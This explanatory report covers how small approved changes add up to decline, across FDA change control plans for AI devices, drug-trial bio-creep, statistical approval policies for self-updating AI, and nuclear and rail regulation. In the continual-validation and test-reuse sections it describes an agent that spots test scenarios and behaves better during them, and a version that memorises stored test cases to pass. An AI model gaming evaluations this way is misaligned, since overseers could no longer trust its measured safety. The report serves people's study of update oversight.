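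The plan's tests measure how well the monitor detects instability that has begun. They cannot show whether its predictions are reliable, or what doctors and nurses would do with a warning about a patient who still appears stable. The plan therefore does not cover prediction, even though this may seem strict when the new model is no worse at its old job and has gained a useful ability.

If a company does not or cannot follow its plan, the FDA calls this a deviation. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", so the company may not lawfully sell it. The FDA can respond with a seizure or a court order. Leaving out a planned change or choosing to file a new submission is not a deviation. If a company believes that its deviation is insignificant, the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss this with the reviewers.

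The company usually applies the flowchart itself and keeps the results in its quality records, as it does with a letter to file. But here the FDA has already seen the criteria, so the company has much less freedom to decide what counts as acceptable.

A manufacturer also cannot freely rewrite its plan. The FDA expects almost any change to the plan to need a new marketing submission, although reviewers will focus on the changed parts. Without this rule, a company whose monitor lost three points of sensitivity could widen the margin from two points to four and release the monitor.

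### Changes that a plan cannot cover

The FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan. The first is an improvement in the device's measured performance, usually through retraining. The second is a change to the device's inputs, such as support for another manufacturer's scanner. The third is an adaptation for a particular group within the device's authorized patient population. Every change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness.

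Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use and should normally keep it within its indications for use, which name the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA says it would have difficulty judging most new indications in advance. It may accept a narrow exception, such as naming another component that doctors can use with the device.

A predetermined change control plan authorizes only the changes it describes. Under a plan for software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, the manufacturer may retrain the software to find more misplaced tubes and extend it to more X-ray machines. If the manufacturer uses the same images to train a model that finds pneumothorax, or air around the lung, it needs a new submission because the plan did not mention this task, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one. Similarly, a plan for skin-lesion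 software may let the manufacturer add suitable smartphones, but a version for patients would need further review.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against treating a predetermined change control plan as blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of a model. The FDA says some changes may be unsuitable for any device's plan. Because it considers each device's risks and benefits, it may accept a change for one product but not for another.

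### Automatic updates, local versions and monitoring

A plan can cover updates that software installs without a person deciding to, including those of a model that keeps learning while in use. The FDA says only that it will consider such proposals, which add complexity, and suggests limiting how far the updates can go. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, explains that in practice manufacturers generally keep the models in marketed devices locked between controlled updates.

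Updates can also be local, with one hospital's version adapting to its own patients. The manufacturer must explain what local conditions justify this. Local updates make it harder to keep records and compare versions, since a hundred hospitals could each have a different "last version". The unmodified device remains a common reference point, but the manufacturer may need to test separately whether each local version still performs well enough.

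Users learn about these changes from the device's labeling. The FDA recommends telling them that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, then describing each update, the evidence behind it and the device's current performance. The label should cover only changes in the user's version. If it describes an improvement that the company has not installed, the device may be misbranded.

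The FDA also expects manufacturers to watch for injuries and falling performance after an update. In its guidance, it asks how the company will notice problems in particular groups of patients and whether there will be criteria for a rollback (restoring an earlier version). But the FDA allows a company to explain why a special monitoring plan is unnecessary, and it asks about rollback only "if applicable".

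This flexibility makes sense for a product with few users or a simple fault. It is riskier for automatic updates, because a bad one could reach many patients before anyone examines the results. A rollback also requires the company to have kept a working earlier version, and it cannot undo treatment decisions that doctors have already made.

### When an updated device becomes a predicate

Section 515C(c) also protects against gradual decline across different products. When a company's predicate is a device with a plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan.

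If planned updates reduce the patient monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 88.5%, a competitor using the monitor as a predicate must still compare its product with the 90% version, so the loss does not lower the standard for the competitor's product. Likewise, if the updates raised sensitivity to 94%, the competitor could still use the 90% version for comparison.

The protection lasts until a new clearance covers the updated monitor. The manufacturer might file a new 510(k) to add the prediction feature, for example. It should summarize the updates already made, and the FDA has to understand how the current device performs before clearing the new version. But the agency "does not intend to re-review the adequacy" of changes made in line with the plan. Once the FDA clears the updated monitor, other companies may use that version as a predicate.

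The manufacturer's own baseline may also change. The FDA defines the original device as the version without any modifications implemented, which a company could take to mean the newly cleared version. If the new plan again allows a two-point loss, the lowest acceptable sensitivity becomes 86.5% instead of 88%. Reviewers could prevent this by keeping the first version as the reference for the new plan, but the guidance does not include that instruction.

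### How many companies use plans

Plans are still uncommon among AI devices. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 through 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first dates from the third quarter of 2023.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a later count with data through April 2026, found 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, including devices without AI. These included 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so use is growing from a low level. Most of the planned changes were the modest, testable kind that the FDA intended: retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimizing the algorithm.

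Both studies counted plans. They do not show how many changes companies have made under them, or whether the updated devices worked better.

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. Companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so the researchers concluded that unidentified barriers other than inexperience must exist. One possible barrier is that many manufacturers have no major update planned when they file. Writing a detailed plan for a change that may never happen takes time, and reviewers can ask for revisions. The FDA may authorize the device only after the company withdraws the plan.

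The practice is also new. Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI* reports that MiRa Jacobs, a director of digital health policy at the FDA, said plans were still in the early stages of development.

### Criticisms of the plans

Some critics find plans too restrictive. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a similar proposal for EU device law, objects that a plan covers only changes a company can foresee when it files. Makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee what they will change. This drawback follows from the purpose of the plan, since reviewers cannot choose a suitable test for a change that nobody has described. A company with an unexpected improvement can still use the ordinary route.

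*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements to surgical AI. This is plausible for frequent retraining with a settled test. The argument is weaker for a large change in what the device does, because the time a fresh review takes is then spent examining new risks.

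Other critics worry that outsiders cannot tell how strict the plans are. Dabek and colleagues checked the public information about each plan for four elements. They found a list of modifications for 90% of plans and a protocol for 83%, but a scheme for notifying users for only 74% and an impact assessment for only 72%. In the radiology study, public documentation scored an average of five on an eight-point scale, and at least one device scored zero. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's own summary.

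A plan may be specific even if it has no public description, because the FDA reviews the full document and lets companies withhold trade secrets from the public summary. Still, a hospital deciding whether to accept an update would want to know how much performance the manufacturer may give up. The FDA recommends publishing the performance requirements, and companies could disclose an acceptance criterion such as the two-point margin without revealing how their model works. The radiology study proposes making standardized public reporting a condition of authorization.

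The full plans may sometimes be vague too. In a footnote to the patient-monitor example, the FDA says a completed plan should contain specific criteria "whenever possible". That wording lets reviewers accept less specific criteria, and the public summaries give too little detail for outsiders to check how often they do.

Monitoring is the most serious weakness. The radiology study found no public summary that described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. Drift is a loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. It can affect an unmodified model, so testing each new version before release does not detect it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline either, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

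The FDA can already ask for monitoring in a plan and require a notice when a device does not work as intended. The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups want the FDA to have new powers to follow AI devices after release, while others consider its existing powers adequate. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Congress has since told the agency to report on any legal changes it would need to oversee that performance.

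## Which comparison prevents a gradual decline?

As the patient-monitor example showed, permitted losses add up if a company compares each version only with the last one. If every new version may score up to five percentage points below the one before it, n updates can lower the score by almost 5n points. Software that gets 90% of its cases right could fall to about 40% after ten updates. With a fixed baseline of 90%, every version has to stay at or above 85%.

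The total of 0.05n is a worst case. To reach it, a developer would have to use up nearly the whole margin every time, and would need an enormous test to prove that a loss of 0.049 is smaller than 0.05. The cap under a fixed baseline can also be exceeded, because a version that is too weak will sometimes pass a test by luck. The arithmetic also leaves out what a company gives up by choosing the stricter comparison.

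### Bio-creep in drug trials

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, so its maker may only need to show that it works about as well. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a non-inferiority trial as a test of whether a new treatment is at most negligibly worse than the standard one, where the margin defines what counts as negligible.

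Bio-creep occurs when a slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next one. For example, drug B passes against drug A, and drug C then passes against drug B. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine trials, warns that small losses can go undetected along this chain if each trial compares a new drug only with its predecessor. It recommends basing the margin at least partly on earlier trials that tested the comparison drug against a placebo.

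Regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If drug B kept half of drug A's effect, C half of B's and D half of C's, D would have only an eighth of A's effect. The study examined registered and published trials and found that the choice of margin does not prevent degradation on average.

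A badly run trial makes bio-creep more likely. If many patients take the wrong drug, the two groups become more alike, and an inferior drug looks "not worse". *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting the new drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. *Through the looking glass* adds that a trial that cannot tell an effective drug from an ineffective one can still find a drug non-inferior.

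### Four ways to approve software updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in diagnostic software. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on planned changes, which did not specify which statistical rules to use. They expected the risk to be higher than with drugs because companies can update software quickly and easily, which leads to longer chains of updates.

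The acceptability test compares a new version with a reference on several measures, such as sensitivity and specificity. The new version must not be worse by more than the margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. This excludes a version that is slightly worse on every measure, but a developer can still reach such a version in two updates. Suppose one update loses 0.04 of sensitivity and gains 0.01 of specificity, and the next does the reverse. With a margin of 0.05, each update passes when compared with its predecessor, but together they lower both measures by 0.03.

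Feng and colleagues compared several policies that use this test:

- Under Reset, the company compares each new version with the last approved one.
- Under Baseline, it compares each new version with the original.
- Under BAC (for "bad approval count"), it compares each new version with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- Under BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), it makes similar comparisons but earns more room for error by proving real improvements.

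Under BAC and BABR, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The company tests a candidate against the oldest version first and stops as soon as the candidate fails a comparison. Each candidate also uses up part of an allowance for mistakes. In the simulations, the allowance under BAC was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps, and the company regained what earlier candidates had used as the window moved past them. If the window never ended, the allowance would gradually run out, and even good updates would have little chance of approval.

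BABR replenishes the allowance when the company proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Ordinary approvals do not replenish it, because otherwise a company could gain unlimited room for error by alternating between two roughly equivalent versions.

### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues set the margin at 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity and ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the software steadily deteriorated over 200 time steps. Each proposed version was 0.025 worse than the current one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, which lasted 100 steps, the proposals improved for the first 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

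The table gives the average result at the end, with one rounded figure for both sensitivity and specificity because they were nearly equal in every case.

| Policy | Reference for each new version | After steady deterioration | After rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Reset | Last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | Original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
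| BAC | Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BABR | Every approved version, with an allowance that grows | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the first simulation, a company using Reset adopted about nine updates and ended with software that was worse than the original by about 0.07 on both measures. This loss was far below the theoretical maximum because the simulated developer took small steps. Under Baseline, the company adopted only about one update, because after two opposite trades a version is worse than the original on both measures and fails the requirement to be better on at least one.

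Baseline did badly in the second simulation. The original software scored only 0.70, so a version could pass with a score well below the 0.80 that the best versions reached. The company adopted about 42 updates on average, including some that made the software worse, and ended at 0.75. That was still better than the 0.71 it got by adopting every proposal untested. A fixed baseline guards against falling below the product's original performance, but it doesn't protect later gains.

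Reset protected those gains because an improved version immediately became the new reference. The declining proposals also seem to have been worse on both measures, so they failed the test even though each decline was small. Proposals that traded one measure against the other, as in the first simulation, would have passed. Whether Reset or Baseline is better therefore depends on what the developer will propose, which reviewers do not know in advance.

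### Comparing with every earlier version

BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because the minimum required performance can rise but never fall. If a company has approved versions with sensitivities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the next one must reach at least 0.75 to be no more than 0.05 below any of them. The original remains among the approved versions used for comparison, so a series of trades cannot lead to something worse than the starting point.

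Keeping every approved version on the list avoids having to choose the best one to compare each candidate with. There may be no single best version, because one may have the highest sensitivity and another the highest specificity.

Improvement is slower under BAC and BABR because a candidate has to pass more tests and the company has to limit its mistakes. In a simulation with 20 time steps, every proposal was 4% better than the version in use. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80, but the average over the whole period was 0.753 under BAC, 0.757 under BABR and 0.771 under Reset. Adopting everything untested gave an average of 0.790. When the developer retrained the software on a growing set of data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under both BAC and BABR and 0.840 under Reset, again with almost no difference at the end.

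Patients would have waited longer for better software, which would have lowered average performance by one to two points. That is a reasonable sacrifice to avoid a permanent loss of seven points, at least if the real developer resembles the simulated ones. The company also has to keep its old versions working so that it can run them on current data.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors forever without holding back many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between.

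### When conditions change

These comparisons assume that a version's past results predict its future results. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They simulated proposals that were worse than the current software on average but better at certain times, as if each version suited a different season. A company using BAC ended with a performance of 0.63, while software that was never updated ended at 0.77. The company had adopted fewer than one update per run on average. Part of the gap arose because performance kept cycling and the simulation stopped at a low point. But BAC, the more careful policy, still did worse than never updating over the whole period, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.71.

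Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, looked for a policy that could cope with such changes. The software can decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, and a hospital could then refer the patient to a human expert. The method runs several approval strategies at once, from very cautious to very eager, and gives more weight to those that have worked best so far. If conditions do not change too sharply between steps, the method can keep the average loss close to or below the loss from always declining.

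In one simulation, the patient population changed whenever repeated statistical testing led to an approval, so each newly approved version was immediately out of date. Repeated testing did poorly in that simulation but well when the population was stable. The learning method, which chose among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations, and it declined to approve new versions more often when conditions were bad.

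Feng also found that leaving software unchanged does not guarantee safety. In the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients, the average loss of an unchanged model that predicted deaths in hospital rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The average error of an unchanged model that predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews rose from 0.85 to 1.15.

Any policy that compares one version with another can miss a decline if the earlier version's performance has also fallen. Suppose the original software's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 because the patients have changed. A new version with a sensitivity of 0.76 would then pass a test that allows it to be up to 0.05 worse than the original, although reviewers would not have accepted 0.76 when they approved the product. To prevent this, the company also needs a limit that does not depend on how any earlier version performs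 today.

### A fixed error limit for the life of the system

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents a method built around such a limit. The paper defines an AI analyst as an agent that analyzes data and reaches a decision, such as whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The method controls false positives (Type I errors), in which the analyst says the products are equivalent when they are not.

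Developers change these agents often, and one change can have a large effect. Sun and colleagues cite a test of an agent whose target false-positive rate was 10%. When researchers replaced the agent's language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5, the estimated rate rose from 8.2% to 78%.

In the paper's own experiments, which use a method called continual validation, no decision may have more than a 5% chance of being a false positive. The developer freezes each proposed version, and software then generates new datasets for which the correct answer is "no". The version may go into use only if a cautious upper estimate of its false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. This limit is below 5% to allow for a small risk that the validation itself makes a mistake.

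That risk is a lifetime budget. Sun and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance that a version above the 4.52% limit will ever go into use, however many updates developers propose. They write this total as δ and reserve a part of it, δ₀, for checking a standard statistical analysis that serves as a fixed reference. Update number r receives this share of the rest:

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

The shares never total more than δ − δ₀, however many updates there are, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds π²/6. If δ is 0.005 and δ₀ is 0.001, the first update may use about 0.0024, the second 0.0006 and the tenth 0.000024.

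Without a budget, the risk accumulates even if every test uses new data. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. A shrinking budget prevents this by requiring stronger evidence for later updates. The number of simulated datasets needed grows slowly, however. By the paper's formula for a sufficient number, the tenth update needs at most about 1.7 times as many as the first, and the hundredth about 2.4 times as many. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) similarly counts each change an agent makes to itself against a fixed error budget.

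Sun and colleagues tried their method on an agent that judges drug equivalence and on another that decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of five methods.

| Method | Drug studies: runs that used a version above 5% | Online shop: runs that used a version above 5% |
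|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 100% | 60% |
| Accept an update if it detects more real effects than the current version | 100% | 95% |
| Test every update on the same fixed set of cases | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only from a list of settings tested before the first update | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers accepted every update, the false-positive rate reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the online shop. With continual validation, it never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively.

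The worst result, a false-positive rate of 81.7%, came from requiring each update to detect more real effects than its predecessor. An analyst that reports effects more readily will report more real ones, but also more false ones. The company would have seen a proven improvement in detection at every step. No choice of reference version helps if the company's comparison leaves out the dangerous error, in this case false positives.

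The list of settings tested beforehand resembles a predetermined change control plan. It was safe but excluded useful decision rules that the developer invented later. Under the list, the final versions had only 52% of the achievable ability to detect real effects in the drug studies and 80% in the online shop, compared with 82% and 96% under continual validation. This supports the complaint that plans exclude changes nobody foresaw. It also suggests that, where a reliable test exists, reviewers could fix the test and the limit in advance and leave the list of changes open. Sun and colleagues propose their method as a statistical framework for evaluating updates under change control plans.

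One run shows how a developer can use a rejection to improve an update. The language model proposed checking the shop's data every day instead of once at the end, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After continual validation blocked this update, the model developed a rule that allowed early launches only when the evidence was very strong. The final version had a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

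A fixed limit still allows some decline. The reference analysis in the drug studies had a false-positive rate of at most 3% in the standard scenarios, and the final analyst's rate was 4.3%. The developer had used most of the allowed increase to gain detection ability, as a manufacturer might use up a non-inferiority margin. Unlike the manufacturer, the developer gets no further allowance, however many updates follow.

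The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the researchers simulated. In the drug studies, the approved versions' rates stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the highest rate was 5.8%. The method also depends on an analyst being unable to tell a simulated study from a real one. An agent that recognized the tests and behaved better during them could pass every time.

### Using the same test again

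Most companies cannot generate realistic new cases at will, so they are tempted to test every update on the same limited set of labeled examples, although developers can gradually learn what it contains. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a version could copy the decisions of a sound analysis on every stored case and return "yes" for everything else. It would pass the test perfectly but have a false-positive rate of 100% on new data. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) suggests releasing less information about the test results as one defense.

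Three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague describe REUSE, a way to reuse a test safely, in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The system that proposes changes learns only which candidate, if any, the test accepted, not any scores. The test data can then influence later proposals only through this history of decisions, and the researchers can count the possible histories.

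Suppose the system proposes eight candidates per round and has had two accepted in the first four rounds. There are six ways to pick the two rounds and 64 ways to pick the winning candidates, which makes 384 possible histories. With eight new candidates in round five, REUSE has to allow for 3,072 possible comparisons. If the overall error limit is 5%, the error allowance for each comparison is about one in 22 million, so only a clear improvement can pass.

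Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on software that classifies forest types, in 30 runs, each with 200 rounds of proposed changes. Each run reused a test set of 2,000 examples. When they adopted the candidate with the largest measured gain, they made 13 changes per run, and 75 of the roughly 390 changes did not improve performance on separate data. With REUSE, they made about three changes per run, and all improved performance on that data.

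The final software improved by about seven percentage points either way, so the useless changes did little lasting harm in this case. They would matter more if each change were expensive or hard to reverse. A simpler statistical correction also prevented every false improvement, but it was so strict that the software gained only 2.35 points.

REUSE also keeps a running total of the minimum proven gain over the starting system. Each test compares a candidate only with the current version, but the proven gains add up, so an auditor can use the total as a conservative measure of cumulative change in performance.

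### Requiring an improvement each time

Comparing each update with the last version leads to bio-creep when the company accepts versions that may be a little worse. If every update must be better than the last version, decline can come only from mistaken approvals. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tests a rule of this kind on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, along with a set of synthetic tasks.

Developers usually accept any update that scores higher on validation data, the data they use to choose between candidates. Sunaryono found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates accepted this way did not improve performance on separate data. These false improvements were most common among the smallest gains, making up between 38% and 64% of updates that appeared to gain half a point or less.

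BRIDGE chooses an update using one part of the data and judges it using another. It also replaces the measured gain with a cautious lower estimate, which must exceed 0.005. A company that now tolerates a loss of 0.05 at each step would, under this rule, have to require that gain instead. The share of false improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7%, but the rule kept only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the usual practice accepted.

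The evidence that BRIDGE prevents bio-creep over a product's life is indirect. Sunaryono judged single updates to many models rather than following one model through a long series of updates. The statistical guarantee covers the average over many tasks and sets no lifetime budget for any one system. The tests covered models that work on tables of data, not language models or agents.

### Applying these comparisons to autonomy

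A company usually increases an agent's autonomy to save time or money and hopes that safety will be no worse. It could rarely prove that removing an approval makes the agent safer, so a rule like BRIDGE would block most increases in autonomy. If the company accepts "not worse" instead, it needs a margin, and the margins add up when each version is compared only with the previous one, as they do for drugs.

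*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a close medical parallel. If doctors try to find out how far they can shorten a treatment by testing each shorter course against the last one that passed, the cure rate can fall a little every time. The paper proposes testing all the durations in the same trial instead. A company could similarly assign invoices at random to a full check by a clerk, a summary list or a monthly sample, and compare all three over the same period. This would keep the original level of oversight in use as a fixed baseline, measured under current conditions.

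The company would also have to choose the right outcome to measure. The invoice agent drafts payments equally well whether or not a clerk checks them, so a test of drafting accuracy would pass all eight autonomy steps under any of the policies above. The steps affect how many mistakes reach the bank and how long they go unnoticed. The company might therefore measure the money lost to wrong payments after staff have corrected what they can. A fixed limit on that loss would stay the same however many steps the company took. But if large losses are rare, a test would need a great many payments to detect a change.

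The hardest requirement to meet is that the test cases resemble the ones the agent will handle afterward. A software update for reading X-rays does not normally change the X-rays, but fraudsters may respond to an increase in the agent's autonomy by sending different invoices. The results that justified the increase would then no longer apply. This resembles Feng's simulation in which each approval changed the population. The useful safeguard there was the option to decline. The invoice agent could similarly decline by returning a payment to the clerk whenever the supplier's details had recently changed.

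## How do nuclear, rail and aviation regulators add up small changes?

Nuclear plants, railways and airliners stay in use for decades, and their owners and makers change them constantly. Regulators in all three industries let most small changes go ahead without a full review, so they need a way to notice when those changes have added up. None of them uses the FDA's method of comparing a changed device with the last cleared one.

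### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

The operator of a US nuclear plant holds a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The license is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 sets out when the operator may depart from that description without a license amendment.

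The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the version in force in July 2026, lists eight criteria, and an operator needs an amendment before making a change that meets any of them. Four concern the amount of risk and apply if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already analyzed, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. Two concern the kind of risk and apply if a change makes possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, however unlikely. The seventh protects the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the eighth protects the methods of calculation. Without the eighth, an operator could use up some of the plant's safety margin and then restore it on paper by switching to a less conservative calculation.

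The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the actions and response times that the safety report assumes of plant staff. Giving a person's task to a machine can therefore count as a change even if the machine was already in the plant.

Under 50.59, the operator compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes earlier changes made under 50.59 even if the operator has not yet revised the document to show them. Because this is last-version comparison, ten changes could each raise the frequency of an accident minimally above the level left by the one before, and the rule would never require the operator to compare the plant after the tenth change with the original plant.

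NEI 96-07, the industry's NRC-endorsed guidance on the rule, limits how far small changes can add up for one kind of risk. An increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident generally counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the dose is 5 units and the limit is 25. The first change may add 2 units, the second 1.8 and the third about 1.6. The increases shrink because each is measured against the gap that remains below a fixed limit. Ten changes could raise the dose to about 18, more than three times the original figure, but no number of changes could raise it to 25. Lower ceilings for some accidents would stop the series sooner.

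The NRC also learns more about these changes than the FDA learns from letters to file. The operator must write an evaluation of each change and send the NRC a short summary at least every 24 months. The operator must keep the records of changes to the facility until the license ends, so an inspector could reconstruct the whole series.

The word "minimal" dates from a reform in 1999. According to an NRC (1997) staff paper, questions about 50.59 arose in 1995, when Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut was found to have been refueling in a way its safety report did not cover. The paper describes the rule as a threshold for deciding when the NRC must approve a change, rather than a test of whether the change is safe. A later staff paper, NRC (1999), says the commissioners wanted to permit minimal increases in risk and took "minimal" to mean more than negligible. This spares operators an application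 for every trivial increase, but somebody has to add up the increases when operators repeatedly make changes that raise risk by more than a negligible amount.

### A running total for the risk of core damage

The NRC adds up some of the changes that need its approval. An operator applying for an amendment can support it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident. The assessment's main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage the reactor core per year of operation. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sorts applications by how much they would increase this frequency. The table converts the guide's figures to accidents per million reactor-years, so 10⁻⁶ per year becomes 1.

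| Calculated increase | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | It satisfies the guide's principle on risk |
| Less than 1 (Region III, "very small") | The NRC considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is considerably above 100 |
| 1 to 10 (Region II) | The NRC considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
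| More than 10 (Region I) | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. An application must satisfy both sets and also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

An imaginary plant has a core damage frequency of 93 per million reactor-years. Its operator wants to make ten changes, such as testing certain valves less often or allowing a backup pump to be out of service for longer. Each change would add 0.9 per million reactor-years to that frequency.

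| Changes made | Increase since the start | Plant total | Latest change judged alone | All changes judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 93.9 | Region III | Region III |
| 2 | 1.8 | 94.8 | Region III | Region II, total below 100 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 99.3 | Region III | Region II, total below 100 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 100.2 | Region III | Region II, total above 100 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 102.0 | Region III | Region II, total above 100 |

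Each of the ten changes is very small on its own, but together they add nine times the Region III limit, and from the eighth change onward they no longer meet the condition for Region II. If the operator submitted all ten as one package, it would be expected under the guide to assess both the individual changes and their combined effect, and the package would not meet the guideline.

To stop an operator from avoiding this by applying ten times, the guide says the NRC's decision process should "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes. With each application, the operator should submit the calculated effect of every earlier change that it sent to the NRC for approval but has not yet included in its risk model. In the example, the second application would therefore include the 0.9 from the first.

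Once the operator updates its model, however, the earlier increases become part of the plant's starting risk. After ten changes, the updated model shows a total of 102, and an eleventh change again adds a "very small" 0.9. Under the guide, the focus would shift to reducing risk only if the total were "considerably higher" than 100, and 102 is only slightly higher. An operator whose plant started at 20 could make almost 90 such changes before the total reached 100. Over the long run, the main constraint is the limit on the total, which the NRC deliberately keeps imprecise.

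Two provisions make the blurriness of the limits less worrying. When results approach the limits, the operator should describe the cumulative impact of its previous changes and the trend in its core damage frequency, which ought to expose the plant in the example. The limits are also firm for operators who have permission to approve certain changes themselves, since they benefit from those changes. They can only refer a result above the limits to the NRC, whose reviewers keep some discretion.

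Under the guide, operators also should not offset risks within a package by trading an increase in the risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a reduction in the risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake. Otherwise, total risk could stay level while the plant became worse at handling the events it is most likely to face.

The guide does not cover changes that operators make without approval under 50.59. These enter the total only when the operator updates its model to match how the plant actually runs. Some influences on risk never enter the total. The NRC acknowledges that a model cannot explicitly assess the effect of an organization's own performance, which could include a maintenance team that has slowly become less careful. Following the guide is voluntary, but an operator that departs from it has to justify its risk analysis in some other way.

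An earlier draft of the guide gave more prominence to counting cumulative risk. Another NRC (1997) paper quotes the draft's fourth principle, which required "proposed increases in risk and their cumulative effect" to be small. In the 2018 version, the principle mentions only the increases, and the cumulative effect appears in a list of expectations below it.

The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) would bring the risk model into 50.59. An operator could use small changes in core damage frequency and large early release frequency to show that an increase in the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions was no more than minimal. The other six criteria would still apply. The NRC took comments until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In a separate June notice (2026),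 the NRC accepted a risk-based industry method as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria.

Numbers would make it possible to add up changes that operators now mostly judge in words. But in explaining the proposal, the NRC discusses whether "a change" causes a very small increase, and ten changes could each pass that test, as they do in the table. The benefit for cumulative risk would depend on whether operators also had to report the sum.

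### Additionality on European railways

European rail law explicitly addresses the accumulation of small changes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), last consolidated in August 2015, sets out a common method for assessing changes to the railway. It covers technical and operational changes, as well as reorganizations that could affect operations or maintenance. The "proposer", usually the company making the change, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgment to decide whether the change is "significant".

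As the European Commission explains in the preamble, a company handles an insignificant change under its own safety procedures. A significant change must go through the regulation's full risk assessment, and an independent body checks the work. Some significant changes also need a decision by the national safety authority.

Article 4 gives six criteria for this judgment:

- how bad the credible worst case would be if the system failed;
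- how new the change is, both to the industry and to the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and step in;
- whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system;
- additionality, meaning the significance of the change together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that the company judged not significant.
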